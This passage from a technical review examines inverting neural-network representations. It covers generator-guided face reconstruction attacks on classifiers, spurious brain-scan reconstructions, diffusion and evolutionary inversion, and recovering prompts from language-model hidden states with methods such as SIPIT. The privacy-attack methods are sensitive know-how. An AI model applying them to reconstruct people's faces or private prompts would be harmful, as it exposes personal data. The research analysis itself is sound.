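Peng and colleagues describe the step as a projection onto the tangent space, but note that it is generally not an orthogonal one. An orthogonal projection only removes the part of a vector perpendicular to that space. J_G J_Gᵀ also multiplies the part along each singular direction by σ², the square of that direction's singular value. If J_G has the columns (10, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and g = (1, 1, 5), the orthogonal projection of g is (1, 1, 0), but J_G J_Gᵀg is (100, 1, 0), which points in a quite different direction. The search moves fastest in the directions where the generator is most sensitive to z, and may hardly move in others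 that are just as realistic.

In the earlier circle example, where f(a, b, c) = a and the target is 0.6, a perfect generator is G(z) = (cos z, sin z, 0). With small steps, a search that starts on the upper half of the circle ends at the original point, (0.6, 0.8, 0). One that starts on the lower half ends at the other realistic match, (0.6, −0.8, 0).

A real generator usually can't match the target exactly. StyleGAN, a widely used GAN, takes a z of 512 numbers, so its range has at most 512 dimensions. Those and the roughly 148,480 dimensions of a ResNet-50 fibre add up to less than the 150,528 dimensions of pixel space, so the range and the fibre normally don't meet. A search through StyleGAN's images then ends at the closest representation it can reach, and papers should report the remaining mismatch alongside the picture.

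### Most of the gradient points away from the range

In the face-reconstruction attacks that Peng and colleagues studied, the pixel gradients looked like noise. To measure how much of a gradient the generator can use, they defined the *alignment score*, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the tangent space:

alignment score = ‖Pg‖ / ‖g‖

P is the orthogonal projection, which they build from the singular vectors of J_G.

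Even a random vector scores about √(k/d), because on average a fraction k/d of its squared length lies along the range. The table gives this baseline for the surfaces in the study.

| Surface | k | d | Score of a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, a small GAN | 100 | 12,288 | 0.090 |
| GAN that also receives a class label | 128 | 12,288 | 0.102 |
| Stable Diffusion's image decoder | 256 | 12,288 | 0.144 |
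| StyleGAN | 512 | 150,528 | 0.058 |

During attacks on ordinary classifiers, the scores were only slightly above the random baseline. They stayed low throughout the search, even as the classifier became steadily more confident that the image showed the right person.

On real training photographs, two ordinary face classifiers scored about 0.15 and 0.18, compared with a baseline of 0.144 for Stable Diffusion's decoder, which Peng and colleagues used here. By squared length, about 2% and 3% of the gradient lies along the surface, compared with 2% for a random vector. An unconstrained search would also follow the 97% or 98% that points off the surface.

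### Does better alignment make inversion work better?

Peng and colleagues proposed that attacks succeed more often when the gradients align better with the generator's range. To test this, they fine-tuned classifiers with an extra loss term that rewards alignment, using the decoder's tangent space at each training image. Even for 64 × 64 images, storing these spaces for about 2,700 photographs took roughly 30 GB, so they limited the experiment to 100 people.

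The table shows the results for FaceNet, a face-recognition network. Attack success is the share of reconstructed faces that a separate network assigned to the right person.

| FaceNet version | Alignment score | Test accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.175 | 96.5% | 77.9% |
| A | 0.253 | 94.9% | 79.7% |
| B | 0.339 | 93.8% | 80.8% |
| C | 0.406 | 91.8% | 69.7% |

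Success rises slightly and then falls. The distance from the reconstructions to real photographs of the person follows the same pattern, and so do the results for another architecture, IR152. Peng and colleagues suggest that version C has lost too much of its ability to recognise people. But the rise is only 2.9 percentage points, and each figure comes from a single run of the attack.

The derivation above gives a reason to expect a weak effect. The search changes z by −ηJ_Gᵀg, which doesn't depend on the part of g perpendicular to the range. Suppose two networks have the same gradient along the range, but one also has a large perpendicular part. Their alignment scores would differ greatly, but their searches would follow the same path. Higher alignment can therefore help only if the part along the range also improves, for instance by pointing more directly at the right face. This may be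 why the score predicted so little in Smith and colleagues' later experiments.

The training term also has a weakness, because it saves computation by measuring the alignment of the summed class gradients instead of each gradient separately. Peng and colleagues claim to prove that this sum gives a bound on the average score, but the inequality fails in simple cases. If t is a tangent direction and n a perpendicular one of equal length, the gradients t + n and t − n each score 0.71, while their sum scores 1. Training could in principle satisfy the term without aligning the gradient of any single class. But the scores measured during attacks on version B also rose, so the training did more than align the sum.

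They also tried to improve the gradients without retraining the classifier, by averaging the gradient at each step over 50 altered copies of the current image. When the copies were randomly cropped, flipped and slightly rotated, success against a ResNet-18 rose from 86.1% to 91.3% on one dataset of celebrity faces and from 81.5% to 93.8% on another. Adding random noise to the copies helped less. Both methods raised the alignment score, but the generator discards the part of the gradient perpendicular to its range, so the higher success must come from a better direction along the range.

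### When realism stops being evidence

The main objection to all such methods is that the generator would have produced a realistic image whatever the representation contained. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, put this in terms of probability. Let T be the statement that an image carries information from its target, and C the observation that the image looks convincing. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio

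Λ = P(C if T is true) / P(C if T is false)

The odds of T after an observation are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio Λ. If a diffusion model's reconstruction looks realistic 95% of the time when it is genuine and 90% of the time when it is spurious, Λ is only 1.06. Someone who began with even odds and saw a realistic image would end up 51% sure that it was genuine.

Now suppose a judge has to pick the original out of 100 candidates by looking at the reconstruction. If the judge picks correctly 90% of the time with a genuine reconstruction and 1% of the time, by chance, with a spurious one, Λ is 90. After a correct pick, the same observer would be 99% sure that the reconstruction is genuine. These probabilities are illustrative, but the difference between the two tests doesn't depend on their exact values.

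Trying several times and keeping the best result also weakens the evidence. In another example from Kamitani and Shirakawa, a spurious output looks convincing 2% of the time and a genuine one 90% of the time, so Λ is 45. If a researcher makes 20 independent attempts and reports the best, the chance of a convincing spurious output rises to 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, and Λ falls to about 2.7. For inversion, it is reasonable to run several searches and keep the result whose representation matches best, but choosing the one that looks most like the original photograph uses information that the representation didn't supply.

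A better generator may produce sharper images that are easier to judge, but they contain no more information about the original photograph, which influences the result only through its representation. Any detail that the representation doesn't determine must come from the generator or from chance.

The objection applies less to studies that compare the reconstruction with the original image. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) trains a network to turn features back into images and treats the quality of the result as a direct measure of how much information the features preserve. For one version of CLIP, the features form a 14 × 14 grid with 768 numbers at each position, which happens to match the number of values in the image (150,528). Closeness to the original is much better evidence of preserved information than realism is, but as with any decoder, part of the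 similarity may come from the training photographs.

An inversion can also mislead when the generator's range differs from the true data manifold. Suppose the generator for the circle example were badly trained and produced a circle of radius 0.5. It couldn't reach the target of 0.6, and the search would end at (0.5, 0, 0). This point would count as realistic because it lies in the generator's range, but it is 0.5 away from the real data and doesn't match the representation.

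In one comparison, Peng and colleagues attacked the same FaceNet classifier by the same method, using generators trained on different collections of faces. The evaluating network recognized the right person in 88.7% of reconstructions when the generator was trained on FFHQ, a varied collection of portraits, but in only 32.1% when it was trained on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs. The classifier held the same information both times, so a failed reconstruction can reflect a gap in the generator's range rather than a loss of information in the classifier.

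### Spurious reconstructions from brain activity

The most detailed tests of the objection come from neuroscience. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) examined two methods that use a brain scan to reconstruct what a person is looking at. In both, a regression model predicts image features, including CLIP features, from the scan, and a diffusion model turns the predicted features into a picture. Both methods had produced impressive images on the Natural Scene Dataset, a large collection of brain scans.

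On a second dataset, designed so that its training and test images don't share categories, the pictures still looked realistic but resembled the originals much less. Even when the person had been looking at a simple geometric shape, the methods produced a realistic scene. An older method, iCNN, gave faithful results on both datasets. It adjusts an image until its VGG19 features match those predicted from the scan. (iCNN and the second dataset come from the same laboratory as the critique.)

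Shirakawa and colleagues then gave one of the diffusion methods meaningless data, which they made by shuffling each voxel's values across the test images. This destroys the link between a scan and the picture the person saw. Following the original study's procedure, they generated five images for each scan and kept the one most similar to the true picture, and the results were still convincing.

This could happen because the test was easy to pass without detailed information. The pictures in the Natural Scene Dataset fell into only about 40 groups, such as giraffes, aeroplanes and tennis, and many test pictures closely resembled training pictures. A method that recognised the group and drew a typical member would do well. When the researchers removed a whole group from the training data, the predicted CLIP features often failed to identify that group even once.

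They trace part of the problem to the regression. Its prediction for a new scan is always a weighted sum of the features of training images:

ŷ = Σ mᵢyᵢ

Here yᵢ is the feature vector of training image i, and the weight mᵢ depends on the new scan. If the training features form a few tight clusters, the predictions can't vary much in other directions, however many features there are. Shirakawa and colleagues call this *output dimension collapse*. *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (2025) proposes letting each feature depend on only a few voxels, which reduces the data needed to predict unfamiliar images.

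Scoring the reconstructions by identification doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the result depends on the number of candidates. Using the predicted CLIP features to pick the right picture from 8,860 candidates succeeded almost 0% of the time. But with only two candidates, accuracy was often above chance, even for groups missing from the training data. Two random pictures usually differ in some obvious way, so a very rough prediction can be enough to tell them apart.

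Inverting a network avoids the regression's errors because the target features are exact. Shirakawa and colleagues came closest to testing this case with a *recovery check*, in which they gave each method the picture's true features instead of features predicted from brain activity. The diffusion methods produced images with the right kind of content but a different appearance, whereas iCNN's images closely resembled the originals.

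Generators don't always prevent faithful recovery. One of the methods also uses features from a VDVAE, a network trained to compress images and rebuild them, and its generator recovered the pictures closely from those features alone. The CLIP features gave much less faithful images, so the outcome depends on what the features contain as well as on the generator. When the features leave out the appearance of a scene, a diffusion model fills it in, and a viewer can't tell from the picture which content was recovered and which the model added.

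### Inverting a classifier with a diffusion model

*FeatInv* (2025) takes a pretrained diffusion model and trains it to use an image classifier's features as a guide while it turns noise into a picture. The goal is to find natural images whose features match the target as closely as possible, for classifiers that include ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and SwinV2, a type of vision transformer.

Unlike a gradient search in z, this method learns a probability distribution over images for each set of features. Different noise gives different images, so repeated runs could show which aspects of a photograph the features don't determine. Ideally, the runs would sample the realistic part of the fibre, which a search from static almost never reaches. But a diffusion model doesn't guarantee that its images match the target, so each one has to be checked with the classifier.

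*FeatInv* uses features that keep their positions in the image. For a 224 × 224 photograph, ResNet-50's last feature map has 2,048 numbers at each of 7 × 7 positions, or 100,352, before the network averages them down to 2,048. Matching the full map constrains the layout much more than matching the averaged features. The published evaluation relies on visual comparisons and a robustness analysis. The scrambling test from neuroscience would work here too. One could shuffle each feature's values across many photographs, run the diffusion model on the result, and see whether the images still looked convincing.

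### A search that uses no gradients

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, combined a generator with an evolutionary search. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze (SnS), looks for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image while keeping the activation of one chosen unit the same. The unit is usually a class score, such as the one for "cup". The method has two goals:

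- *stretch*: maximise the distance from the reference, either in pixels or in the activations of a chosen layer
- *squeeze*: minimise the change in the unit's activation

The generator turns 4,096 numbers into an image. In each of up to 500 rounds, an algorithm called CMA-ES draws 50 sets of these numbers at random, ranks the resulting images on both goals, and shifts its next draws towards the best 30%. The method needs only activations, so it could also work on living neurons, for which no gradients exist.

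Tausani and colleagues compared SnS images with metamers made by the gradient method of Feather and colleagues, using the same 120 photographs and two ResNet-50s, one standard and one adversarially trained. Twelve other networks, six standard and six adversarially trained, then sorted the images into 12 categories, where guessing would be right about 8% of the time. In the table, "layer" means the layer where the search matches the reference (for metamers) or moves away from it (for SnS images).

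| ResNet-50 and layer | Metamers, standard judges | Metamers, robust judges | SnS, standard judges | SnS, robust judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, pixels | 99.9% | 98.9% | 39.7% | 22.4% |
| Standard, middle | 93.9% | 88.3% | 47.6% | 25.6% |
| Standard, late | 31.0% | 12.1% | 77.9% | 63.6% |
| Robust, pixels | 99.8% | 98.9% | 84.3% | 93.6% |
| Robust, middle | 99.7% | 98.5% | 72.2% | 85.7% |
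| Robust, late | 99.4% | 99.0% | 72.1% | 88.8% |

At the standard network's late layer, the SnS images are much easier to recognise than the metamers, although they are further from the reference. Their average distance from it in that layer's activations is 858, compared with 385 between photographs of the same class. For the robust network, the metamers are easier to recognise at every layer.

SnS pushes the image away from the reference in the late layer's 25,088 activations, so the result lies far outside that layer's fibre. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the fibre contains recognisable images that gradient descent fails to find. SnS keeps only one later number roughly constant. Fixing one number leaves at least 150,527 dimensions of images, and many of these images are recognisable, since a photograph of a different cup, for example, can have the same "cup" score.

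It is also doubtful that the metamers in this comparison lie on the fibre. For the standard network's late layer, their average distance from the reference was 357, only slightly less than the 385 between different photographs of the same class. The 31% and 12% recognition rates may therefore be partly due to the search failing to reach its target, though Feather and colleagues found late-layer metamers hard to recognise even when the match was good.

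All the SnS images come from the same generator, yet the robust judges' accuracy ranges from 22.4% to 93.6%, so this generator doesn't guarantee a recognisable picture. Tausani and colleagues chose an older model over a large GAN or a diffusion model because either of those might add photographic detail that the units under study don't encode. With the generator and the search held fixed, differences between the standard and robust networks' results must come from the networks themselves. A difference in realism between two networks can therefore be informative, even though a single realistic image is weak evidence about either.

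Human viewers gave similar results for the SnS images. When 25 people saw each image for 50 milliseconds, they recognised images from the robust network more easily than those from the standard network. Among the standard network's images, those from the late layer were the easiest to recognise. The participants didn't see the metamers, so the comparison between the two methods is based only on results from networks.

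The goal itself may explain why recognition is low for the standard network's pixel-stretched images. They are about twice as far from their references in pixel space as photographs of the same class are from each other, and reaching that distance favours extreme brightness and contrast. Stretching a late layer doesn't directly reward such changes, so the pixels can stay more ordinary.

Tausani and colleagues also estimated the dimension of a set of invariant images for one unit, using 500 examples, and got values between 10 and 30. But if the generator's range has its full 4,096 dimensions, fixing one activation should normally leave 4,095. The low estimate describes the images that SnS finds, which all lie near the limit of how much an image can change while the unit's activation stays about the same. Nearest-neighbour methods also underestimate high dimensions when they have so few examples.

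The study can't show whether avoiding gradients makes images more recognisable, because SnS differs from the metamer method in its optimiser, its goal and its use of a generator. CMA-ES also finds changes that improve the score by comparing many candidates, so it may exploit some of the same weaknesses as gradient descent. A fairer test would use both optimisers to match the full late-layer representation through the same generator. If the matches were equally close but people recognised only the images from CMA-ES, the difference would be due to the optimiser.

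## Does the answer differ for language models?

Two different texts almost never share exactly the same representation in a language model, so an exact match identifies the original text. But gradient descent can't move through text in small steps, so it has to search a continuous space where almost every point corresponds to no text, and it can end at a string of unrelated words.

### Counting strings

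A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. If input length is limited, the set of possible inputs is finite, so a fibre is a set of separate strings and has no dimension in the sense used for images. For text, "realistic" means fluent. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, strings of 20 tokens. If each position allowed 30 plausible tokens, about 10³⁰ of these strings would be fluent, or about one in 10⁶⁴.

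The smallest GPT-2 represents a text by 768 numbers at its last token. At 16 bits each, these numbers can take about 2¹²²⁸⁸, or 10³⁶⁹⁹, different combinations of values, far more than the number of strings, so each string could have its own vector. Images cannot all have their own vector, because there are about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁸ possible 224 × 224 colour images with 256 brightness levels, but 2,048 features of 16 bits can take only about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ combinations of values.

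Long enough texts reach the same limit. Specifying an arbitrary token takes about 15.6 bits, so GPT-2's 12,288 bits can't distinguish all strings of more than 786 tokens, and the model accepts up to 1,024. Fluent text needs far fewer bits per token because it is more predictable.

### The injectivity theorem

Counting shows only that one-to-one encoding is possible. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that it almost always happens in decoder-only transformers, the usual design for models that generate text, in which each position sees only itself and earlier tokens. They make three assumptions:

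- The network's components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that GELU units satisfy and ReLU units don't.
- The initial weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training takes a finite number of gradient steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Then, with probability 1, no two prompts within the model's length limit have the same representation at the last token.

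The proof fixes two prompts, s and s′, and treats the weights θ as the variable:

h(θ) = ‖f(s; θ) − f(s′; θ)‖²

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that separate the two prompts, so the function isn't zero everywhere, and random weights have zero probability of making the prompts collide. For example, if a network multiplies a token's number by a weight w, the tokens 2 and 5 collide only when w is exactly 0. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the result holds for all of them together. A gradient step also can't map a region of weights with positive volume into a set of zero volume, so training doesn't create collisions.

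This argument doesn't carry over to continuous images, because there are uncountably many pairs of them. Even if each pair collides only for a negligible set of weights, these sets together could cover every possible network.

The theorem in *Language models are injective and hence invertible* covers only strings of tokens, not arbitrary vectors. A blog post with the same title correctly notes that activation functions and normalisation layers are not injective, and argues that the paper's title may therefore mislead. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) also distinguishes token strings from arbitrary vectors, and adds that an arbitrary input that approximately reproduces a model's outputs need not resemble the original input at all.

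A more practical limit is that the proof treats weights as real numbers. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to every layer but notes that it does not cover low-precision arithmetic or gradient clipping, both common in training.

### Looking for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues compared the representations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any of their models. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two prompts were 0.62 apart, and the collision threshold was 0.000001. They then took the ten prompts with the closest representations, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model for this second test, but GPT-2's vocabulary allows at most about 126 billion. Both tests cover a negligible share of all strings, so they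 support the theorem but don't establish it for real, finite-precision models.

Rounding activations can create collisions. When von Strauss rounded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 8 bits, no prompts in a large sample collided, but at 4 bits 1,713 pairs did. Nikolaou and colleagues had found no collisions after rounding models' *weights* to 4 bits. The difference makes sense because a network with coarse weights can still produce activations that differ by small amounts.

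### Recovering text one token at a time

Nikolaou and colleagues also give a recovery algorithm, SIPIT. It needs the representation at every position, not just the last. Because a position depends only on its own token and the earlier ones, the algorithm can work from left to right:

1. Start with the tokens recovered so far.
2. Try a candidate for the next token and run the model.
3. If the result matches the observed representation at that position, keep the token and move on. Otherwise, use gradients to choose another candidate.

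For 20 tokens, this takes at most about a million trials instead of 10⁹⁴. On 100 prompts of that length, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2's representations in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order also recovered every token but took more than an hour. HardPrompts, an earlier method that uses gradients to adjust a whole prompt at once, recovered nothing.

A tenth of the test prompts were random token strings, and SIPIT recovered those too. The method doesn't favour fluent text, so its output is fluent only if the original prompt was.

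### Exact representations and noisy ones

An injective model can still give two texts representations so close together that a little noise makes them indistinguishable. Von Strauss proves that representations are certain to stay distinct only if each moves by less than half the smallest distance between any two. For the Llama-3.1-8B prompts, this limit is 0.31. Each representation has 4,096 coordinates, so Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 per coordinate typically moves it farther than that. But the limit is for the worst case, and random noise mostly points away from the other prompts, so the representations may stay distinct under much more noise in practice.

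*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) tested noise designed to prevent the recovery of prompts, with the most noise on the coordinates that least affect the model's predictions. An inversion method that recovered 94% of GPT-2 prompts from clean representations recovered none from the noisy ones. But the noise probably makes the model much less accurate. Bell tried 1,536 kinds of Gaussian noise, and none combined moderate privacy with moderate usefulness against an attacker who adapted to the noise.

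Recovery is also harder from a single vector, which is what many search systems store for each document. A 20-token prompt gives SIPIT 15,360 numbers, while the last position alone has 768. The theorem implies that those 768 determine the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave recovering it efficiently to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) describes an existing approach, Vec2Text, which trains a second model to revise a guess until its embedding matches the target vector. As with an image decoder, some of the recovered text's fluency may come from the second model's training.

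### Searching between the tokens

Tokens are discrete, but gradient descent needs inputs that it can change gradually, so researchers optimise continuous inputs instead. One option is to optimise the *embeddings*, the vectors that the model uses in place of tokens. In the smallest GPT-2, each embedding has 768 numbers, so the embeddings of 20 tokens form a point in a 15,360-dimensional space. The 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token strings are isolated points in that space.

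In this continuous space, fibres have a dimension again. The input has 20 × 768 = 15,360 numbers, so matching only the last position's 768 numbers leaves at least 14,592 dimensions of solutions, almost none of which correspond to text. Matching all 20 positions gives as many equations as unknowns, so counting dimensions no longer guarantees that unwanted solutions exist. But if moving the input in some directions barely changes the representation, the search can still match it closely while far from the right tokens.

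The other option is to optimise *token logits*, which are scores for every token in the vocabulary at each position. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings at each position. When the search ends, the answer is the sequence of tokens with the largest weight at each position.

Searching over mixtures of words adds another ambiguity, because different mixtures can have the same embedding. Suppose embeddings are single numbers, with "cat" at 0, "the" at 0.5 and "dog" at 1. An equal mixture of "cat" and "dog" then gives the model exactly the same input as "the". If the true word is "the", the search could match its target perfectly with this mixture, but choosing the word with the largest weight would return "cat" or "dog". In GPT-2, a mixture has 50,256 independent weights but its embedding has only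 768 numbers, so even very different mixtures can have the same embedding.

Digital photographs are also discrete, but rounding a pixel to the nearest of 256 brightness levels makes no visible difference. Rounding an embedding to the nearest token can change the word, but it can completely remove the search's remaining error if the search ends close enough to the right token.

### Fluent text or unrelated tokens?

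Badger (2024), in *Masked Mixers for Language Generation and Retrieval*, tried to recover input text from a model's last hidden layer, much like inverting an image from noise. The method started from random embeddings, took 500 gradient steps to match that layer, and then converted the result to tokens. It recovered little if any of the text from small transformers designed for simple stories, but recovered it almost perfectly from untrained "masked mixers", which replace the transformer's attention layers with convolutions.

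Badger concludes that transformers lose most of the information about their input. The injectivity theorem suggests instead that the information is there, but the search ends at embeddings that match closely without corresponding to the original text. Badger's check on the search is consistent with this, because it accepts any match about as close as a slightly noisy copy of the original would give.

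Onoo and colleagues, whose work on images tested recovery from noisy features, got much better results by optimising token logits. For text, they used 64 passages of up to 256 tokens from C4, a collection of web pages, and ran each search for 10,000 steps. They measured the *token error rate*, the share of tokens that differ from the original. The table shows the results for BERT, a model that reads text in both directions, on one passage about a snowboarding competition.

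| Noise variance ÷ clean variance | Layer 0 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 15% |
| 0.56 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| 1.8 | 0% | 2% | 6% | 28% |
| 24 | 57% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 9,999 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the error rate is low, the output reads like the original with a few stray words. At layer 9, some mistakes are close in meaning to the original, such as "previous year" for "last year", and others are unrelated. With the heaviest noise, the search returns a jumble of words and word fragments. It never produces a different passage that is fluent throughout, unlike a search with an image generator, which can produce a realistic picture of the wrong thing.

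Some of the errors come from the search itself. At layer 9, the error rate fell from 15% without noise to 6% with a little noise, even though noise can't add information about the text.

Across all 64 passages, BERT and OPT-350m allowed nearly perfect recovery from lower layers, even when the noise variance was about ten times that of the features. GPT-2 and some other sizes of OPT did worse, though still better than chance. Neither representation width nor vocabulary size explained the differences. The injectivity theorem doesn't explain them either, since it covers GPT-2 but not BERT, which isn't decoder-only, or OPT, which uses ReLU units.

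Słowikowski and Majewski combined a continuous search with SIPIT's left-to-right order. For each position, they optimised an embedding until GPT-2's representation matched the target, then tested the tokens nearest to that embedding and kept the first one that reproduced the target. This recovered 66.9% of 10-token passages from C4 exactly with 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates.

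They attribute the improvement to the larger number of candidates, but they reached about 84% in their own tests with 2,000 steps and 2,000 candidates, so the extra steps seem to account for roughly half of it. And 10,000 candidates are a fifth of the vocabulary, so checking candidates directly identifies many of the tokens that the gradient search does not. SIPIT, which tests a real token at every step, recovered all 100 passages at 0.65 seconds per token, while the continuous search recovered 96% of them at 30.6 seconds per token.

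Common words such as "the" and "of" caused the most failures. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the embeddings of such words lie close together, so a small error is enough to select a neighbour. This is plausible, but the researchers report the number of failures for each word, not the rate, and common words have more chances to fail.

A wrong token is easy to detect. When Słowikowski and Majewski ran the recovered tokens back through the model, the total error was about 10⁻¹¹ for correct passages and around ten orders of magnitude larger by the end for incorrect ones. Someone inverting a text can therefore check the result without seeing the original, whereas a close match can't confirm that an inverted image is correct.
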